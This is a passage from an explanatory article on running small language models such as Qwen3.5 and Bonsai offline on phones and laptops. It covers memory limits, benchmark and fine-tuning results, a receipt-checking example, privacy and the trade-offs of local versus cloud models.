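| Maths | 95.3 | 93.4 | 91.7 |
| Coding | 88.7 | 86.0 | 81.9 |
| Tool use | 80.0 | 74.0 | 66.0 |
| Following instructions | 78.4 | 71.8 | 65.8 |
| Knowledge | 83.1 | 77.0 | 73.4 |
| Images | 72.6 | 65.2 | 59.6 |
| All 15 tests | 85.0 | 80.5 | 76.1 |

These results, especially in maths, are remarkable for a model with little more than one bit per weight. But PrismML overstates how well the 3.9 GB phone version performs. It says tool use is within "a few points" of full precision, when the score is 14 points lower. It also calls coding "nearly untouched", although the failure rate rises from 11% to 18%.

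It is hard to tell whether the small Bonsai beats Qwen3.5-4B. On PrismML's two instruction tests, the 4B averages 74.5 in Qwen's card, compared with 65.8 for the Bonsai. On the two image tests, the 4B averages 75.7 and the Bonsai 59.6. But 75.7 is also higher than the 72.6 PrismML measured for the uncompressed 27B, and a 4B is unlikely to be better than a newer model with more than six times as many weights. The two companies probably tested under different conditions, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

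Speed is a clearer drawback. The phone has to read nearly 3.9 GB for every token it generates, which limits the iPhone 17 Pro to about 19 tokens per second. Each prompt token also takes about six times as much arithmetic as with the 4B. PrismML labels its iPhone demonstration as using a cached image, so the clip leaves out the time the phone took to process it.

Alibaba's later open-weight models include some that are far too big for these devices. Alibaba Cloud offers Qwen3.6-35B-A3B for download, and the Qwen3.8 generation started with models of 27 billion and 2.4 trillion weights, according to *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates*. The newer Qwen4-35B-A3B has a large lookup table of text patterns that the runtime can leave on the SSD and read a few rows at a time, so the whole model doesn't have to fit in memory. Even so, Unsloth's *Qwen4 35B-A3B* lists about 18 GB of memory for a 3-bit version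 and 9.8 to 10.8 GB for a 1-bit one.

The table uses the earlier memory budgets, which allow an app about 6 GB on a 12 GB iPhone and reserve 4 GiB for the system on a PC without a separate graphics card.

| Model | Weights in memory | 12 GB iPhone | 8 GB PC | 12 GB PC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, 4-bit | 2.8 GB | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bonsai 27B, smaller version | 3.9 GB | Yes | Barely | Yes |
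| Bonsai 27B, larger version | 5.9 GB | No | No | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 4-bit | 6.0 GB | No | No | Yes |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B, 1-bit | 9.8–10.8 GB | No | No | No |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B, 3-bit | 17.2–19.4 GB | No | No | No |

On a 12 GB PC, the larger Bonsai is a viable alternative to the 9B because the two files are almost the same size, but the Bonsai will process prompts more slowly.

For smaller devices, PrismML also offers Bonsai models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights. If the 8B uses the same 1.71-bit format, it takes about 1.7 GB, which is between the sizes of the 4-bit Qwen3.5-2B and 4B files. Liquid AI's LFM2.5 2.6B and the 0.9B and 3.7B models in the K2-Horizon family are other candidates with fewer than 5 billion weights.

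Artificial Analysis ranked Qwen3.5-4B first among models under 5 billion weights in March, nine months ago. It has changed its index since then, so its newer scores can't show whether the 4B still ranks first. For example, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini scored 20 points in November 2026 and the 4B scored 27 in March, but this doesn't mean that Inkling 2 Mini is weaker.

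## What people use the models for offline

People chat with these models and show them photos without a connection, using phone apps and public web pages. The uses with measured results are narrower, such as copying event details from a message into a calendar. Coding help and video summaries were also promised in launch coverage, but there is little sign that anyone has tested either on a phone or an ordinary laptop.

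### Chat apps, BECoach and the browser

Locally AI offers image input with all its Qwen3.5 sizes. One user praised the 2B model's vision on an iPhone but didn't describe the pictures, so the comment shows that the feature works but not how well.

On Android, the free app Off Grid runs GGUF files of all four sizes. Its developer's guide, Chherawalla's *How to Run Qwen 3.5 on Your Android Phone in 2026*, gives a plausible speed of about 18 tokens per second for the 2B on a Snapdragon 8 Gen 3. The guide also lists audio as an input, but the models accept only text, images and video. It recommends compressing the KV cache to "roughly triple" the speed, but that can't work in a short chat, where the cache is only a few percent of the data the phone reads for each token.

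BECoach is a coaching assistant for iPhone built around the 4B model. Its maker, APEX LEARN, promises "No cloud. No API calls." The model card gives only the command for an ordinary 4-bit conversion of Qwen's file, so any coaching manner probably comes from instructions the app adds to the prompt rather than from extra training. The same file in another app should behave like any other 4B. The card includes no test of the coaching. It lists eight downloads in a month, which would mean very few new users if the app downloads its model from that page, as the card's sample code does.

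The models can also run in a web browser through WebGPU, which gives web pages access to the graphics chip. Hugging Face's *LFM2.5 1.2B Thinking WebGPU* page lists a demo that runs the 0.8B, 2B and 4B. GitHub's *WGPU Qwen3.5 0.8b* is a small open-source app that lets the user drag in a picture and ask about it, and it displays the speed as it answers. For text alone, Hugging Face's *qwen35-2b-webgpu* packs the 2B into about 1.07 GB. All of these need a connection at first to load the page and the weights. They suit someone who wants to try a model before installing anything, though a gigabyte is a large download for a web page.

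### Calendar entries, messages and other private text

The best evidence of useful work on a phone comes from *Mobile AI Factory* (Li, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), a University of Washington paper. It describes a system that fine-tunes a small model for one task and picks a version the target phone can run. One task was to extract the calendar event from a text and write it as JSON, a format other software can read. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the extracted details match the correct ones.

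| Model | Calendar score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, 4-bit, untrained | 0.036 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, with five examples | 0.634 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash, with five examples | 0.669 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, 4-bit, fine-tuned | 0.811 |

The fine-tuned file is 517 MB. When the team ran it on a OnePlus 15 with the same test texts, the score was identical on the CPU and 0.002 lower on the GPU.

The comparison is somewhat tilted toward the small model, because the two cloud models had their reasoning switched off and the system had used the same test texts to choose between versions of its own model. But a fine-tuned 0.8B model also beat Claude on fresh data, scoring 0.828 to Claude's 0.652 on a task of finding the names of drugs and diseases.

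The 0.8B was also trained to sort short requests into 151 categories, which raised its score from 0.372 to 0.864. That would be good enough for an app that routes voice commands if it can prompt the user again when confidence is low. Li and colleagues got 0.913 on detecting spam texts with SmolLM2-360M, a model half the size of the smallest Qwen3.5, so a simple filter may not need Qwen.

The wait for an answer depends heavily on the phone. The OnePlus 15 could process a 256-token prompt and generate a 48-token answer in under a second with the 4-bit 0.8B model. Both it and the older Galaxy S23 could do the same within four seconds with the 8-bit 2B model. On the Redmi 9A, a budget phone with 4 GB of memory, even the fastest model tested took 10 seconds.

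There is less evidence for summaries. Aria Compute's *Model Card for Qwen3.5-0.8B (Aria Quant Bundle, q4)* suggests using the model to summarise notifications and messages, but the company hasn't finished testing the quality of that file. Li and colleagues tested summaries of conversations, but their best models came from the older Qwen3 family. They scored each summary by how much of its wording matched a human-written one, which doesn't show whether it gets a name or a time wrong.

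### What fine-tuning changes

After fine-tuning, small models can perform nearly as well as larger ones. In *How Small Can You Go?*, Huang, Drietomský and colleagues (2026), mostly at Mastercard, trained models to split the condensed text of card transactions into ten fields, such as merchant name, city and postcode. They used 6,125 expert-labelled training examples. The field score below is F1, which penalises both missed and wrong fields.

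| Model | Field score before | Field score after | Records entirely right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 27.1 | 94.6 | 87.4% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 55.1 | 94.6 | 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 75.8 | 96.6 | 91.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.8 | 96.6 | 91.3% |

Training cut the 4B's lead over the 0.8B from 49 points to 2, so an app developer with a few thousand good examples can choose the 0.8B and save most of the memory. The scores are slightly optimistic because Huang and colleagues used the test records to pick each model's best stage of training. They also ran the models at 16 bits on a workstation, but the calendar trial suggests the benefit remains at 4 bits on a phone.

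Moving to a larger model without training helps much less. In *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026), a study of customer-support tasks, the average of eight scores rises from 41 for the untrained 2B to 46 for the 4B and 50 for the 9B.

Most people don't have thousands of labelled examples of their own notes, but they can put a handful in the prompt, which is called few-shot prompting. There seem to be no published trials of this with the small Qwen3.5 models. Li and colleagues tested it on the much larger Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Five examples raised its calendar score from 0.204 to 0.624, presumably because they showed the expected format, but did not help with a harder parsing task. Trying it on a phone requires little beyond a longer prompt.

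### Why narrow tasks suit small models

The calendar and transaction tasks take little stored knowledge because the answer is already in the prompt, and the model has to find it and copy it into a fixed form. Open factual questions require knowledge that models of these sizes lack, and the 4B usually guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

First aid is a good example of the harder kind of question. In *HandsOnAid*, Salvi, Muna and Mushfique (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 2B, an older Google model, on 5,550 questions and answers and ran it on a Pixel 7 Pro in airplane mode. The phone took about 15 seconds per answer. The best version averaged 2.51 out of 5, and 13% of its ratings were 0 or 1, the marks for answers that were dangerous, wrong or empty. The researchers also had the model check its answers for danger and replace the unsafe ones, but this didn't raise the score, and a frightened person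 beside a patient can't check the answers either.

That result doesn't apply to every small model. In *Offline-First Quantized AI*, Okenla, John and colleagues (2026) tested models for a Nigerian maternal-health assistant. Clinicians accepted 147 of 150 answers from the newer Gemma 4 E2B, though by a different standard from the first-aid test. The team also considered Qwen3.5-0.8B at 4 bits, which answered faster, was slightly better at the narrower job of calling tools, and had a peak memory use of 1.7 GB, compared with 4.2 GB for Gemma. But over 45 conversations, Qwen scored only 2.18 out of 4 for remembering and using what the user had said earlier, while Gemma scored 3.89. The team chose Gemma because a health assistant that forgets how far along a pregnancy is can give the wrong advice.

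In *Democratizing AI with Small Language Models* (2026), Qwen3.5-2B without further training formatted its output correctly every time on a set of structured tasks, but only 65% of its answers were right. Narrow tasks are safer only if something outside the model checks the content. For a receipt, simple addition can cover much of that check.

### A receipt total in airplane mode

The example below is an illustration, not a trial. Its amounts come from a sample receipt in *Built a Reliable Receipt OCR + LLM Pipeline with llama.cpp*, a blog post by the software company iunera. The receipt has a line marked "Total: 93.35", a subtotal of 117.20, tax of 5.86 and an order total of 123.06, so a careless reader could easily pick the wrong number.

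1. **Image to tokens.** The user loads the 2B with its vision encoder, switches on airplane mode and photographs the receipt. The app shrinks the photo to 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, which become 1,024 tokens. At Mirai's speeds for the A18 Pro, the language model reads them in about 2.4 seconds, not counting the encoder's own work.
2. **Prompt.** The user types: "Copy the subtotal, tax and order total exactly as printed. If one is missing, write 'not printed'." Thinking stays off, since it doesn't help the 2B read text.
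3. **Answer.** The model should write 117.20, 5.86 and 123.06. That takes about a second.
4. **Check.** The user adds the first two numbers with a calculator. 117.20 + 5.86 = 123.06, so the three amounts agree. If the model had given 93.35 as the order total, the sum would have exposed the mistake.

Asking for all three amounts uses a few extra tokens but makes the check possible. If the check fails, the user should look at the paper receipt, because asking the model whether it is sure adds no new information.

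iunera ran a similar process on about 100 real receipts, using a computer's CPU. A separate program first turned each photo into text, and a Qwen model then extracted the fields. According to iunera's *Processing 100 Receipts Locally with OCR and LLMs on CPU*, the whole process took about 4 to 6 seconds per receipt with the 0.8B and 8 to 12 with the 2B. Common faults included invented products, duplicated totals and broken JSON. Better prompts didn't cure them, so iunera added a rule that the items minus any discounts must roughly equal the total.

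iunera's *Best Qwen Model for Receipt Extraction (0.8B vs 3B)* calls the 0.8B too unreliable, because it left out fields and got totals wrong, and prefers the 2B. It gives no accuracy figures. The 1.5B and 3B models in the same comparison must come from an older family, since Qwen3.5 has no such sizes.

The sample output in that post looks convincing but fails iunera's own check. The seven prices add up to 445.64, but the listed total is 490.64. One item has a quantity of two, but counting its price twice gives 506.59, which doesn't match either. The garbled address suggests that iunera may have altered the receipt before publishing it.

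The closest measurement of how well Qwen3.5 reads totals from photos is for the earlier Qwen3-VL. In Hugging Face's *vlm receipt extractor*, that model got the total exactly right on 75 of 100 receipts before fine-tuning and 90 after. Before fine-tuning, it often misread the Indonesian amount 25.000, which means twenty-five thousand, as 25.0. Checking that the items add up to the total wouldn't catch this error if the model made it on every line, because all the amounts would shrink by the same factor.

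Fine-tuning a model for a task doesn't guarantee accuracy. Nexora trained both the 0.8B and the 2B to transcribe text from images, including receipts. On 100 test images, the 0.8B transcribed 27 perfectly and the 2B 24, and each got about one character in five wrong. Nexora doesn't give scores for the original models, so it's unclear whether the training improved them or made them worse. The 2B seems accurate enough to save some typing on receipts, but not to keep accounts without someone checking its output.

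### Translation, coding and video

Nobody seems to have published a test of Qwen3.5 translating on a phone without a connection. *SnakeTranslate* (2026) tests how well the 4B base model translates, but it uses "offline" to mean translating complete sentences rather than live speech. On one set of texts, the 4B scored 0.760 on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, and 0.819 after fine-tuning. TranslateGemma-27B, a much larger specialist model, scored 0.857. The 4B is probably good enough to get the gist of a menu or a sign, but it is a poor choice for medicine labels or contracts because a traveller who can't read the other language can't check the translation.

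Code is easier to check because the user can run it. The best evidence on coding is still the data-engineering study, in which the 4-bit 9B model solved 80% of the tasks.

VentureBeat suggested giving the models whole projects of up to 400,000 lines of code, in a context of 1 million tokens. That allows 2.5 tokens per line, which is too few for most code. A million tokens is also nearly four times the models' stated context length, and the 4B's cache alone would take about 30 GiB at 16 bits. On an ordinary laptop, it is more realistic to ask for one short function at a time and test each one.

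VentureBeat also suggested summarising videos of up to 60 seconds, filling in forms and operating other apps, but cited no trials of these on a phone. Its warning about operating other apps is sensible, because a small mistake in an early step can make all the later steps go wrong.

### What stays on the device

When a model runs locally, prompts and photos don't have to leave the phone. This is an advantage for medical notes, bank messages or a client's documents. But the app, not the model, determines what gets sent.

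The Nigerian health assistant answers without a connection, but it also stores records of conversations and usage and sends them to its service when the phone reconnects. In testing, 46 of 47 transfers succeeded. The transfers are part of the design and may be useful to a health programme, but a user who saw the app working in airplane mode could easily conclude that the conversation would stay private.

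Chherawalla recommends testing Off Grid in airplane mode and promises that the app collects no usage data. The test proves only that the model can run without a network. Off Grid's open-source code is better evidence, since anyone can look for the parts that send data. With a closed-source app, a cautious user can read the privacy policy and watch the app's network traffic after the phone reconnects.

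Training can expose data even if the finished model runs offline. In Mobile AI Factory, the cloud model that directs the work reads a sample of the training examples. This is harmless if the data is public, but not if it includes a company's private messages. A fine-tuned model can also memorise personal details and repeat them to other users, and *Not All 4-bit Quantizers Are Equal* (2026) points out that running the model in-house doesn't remove those details.

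Without a connection, a model can't look up anything newer than its training data, such as a new law or today's train times. An app can include reference texts, as the health assistant does with 21,673 reviewed passages, but they help only when the app finds the right passage and the model uses it properly. Okenla and colleagues compared Gemma's answers to 74 questions with and without reference passages. The passages improved 11 answers, left 52 about the same and made four worse. Another seven got lower ratings for reasons the team couldn't establish.

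### The case for a cloud model, and the reply

The simplest argument for using a cloud model is Neowin's complaint that the 2B model isn't capable enough, and the measurements support it for broader tasks. Even at calling tools correctly, a fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.852 in Li and colleagues' tests, behind Claude Sonnet 5 at 0.879 and DeepSeek v4 Flash at 0.896. Fine-tuning had raised its score by only 0.034. A cloud service can also look things up, and it doesn't fill the phone's memory.

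People who prefer local models mostly give reasons other than quality. Paul Couvert argued for the small models because they are "Offline and open source", and the developer Karan Kendre stressed that they ran on his own laptop for free. Others can't use the cloud. *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (2026) uses Qwen3.5-9B to sort government documents that officials haven't yet cleared for release, and argues that sending them to an outside service is often legally or politically impossible. It ran the model on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, so its argument supports local models in general more than phone use. Many of the health assistant's users can't count on a connection.

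The case for running a model locally is strong for private text, places with poor coverage and small jobs that someone repeats hundreds of times. It is weak for someone with a good connection who occasionally asks a hard question that isn't private, because a cloud model will give a better answer. Many people will want both, using the phone's model for receipts and messages and a cloud model for questions whose answers they can't check themselves.
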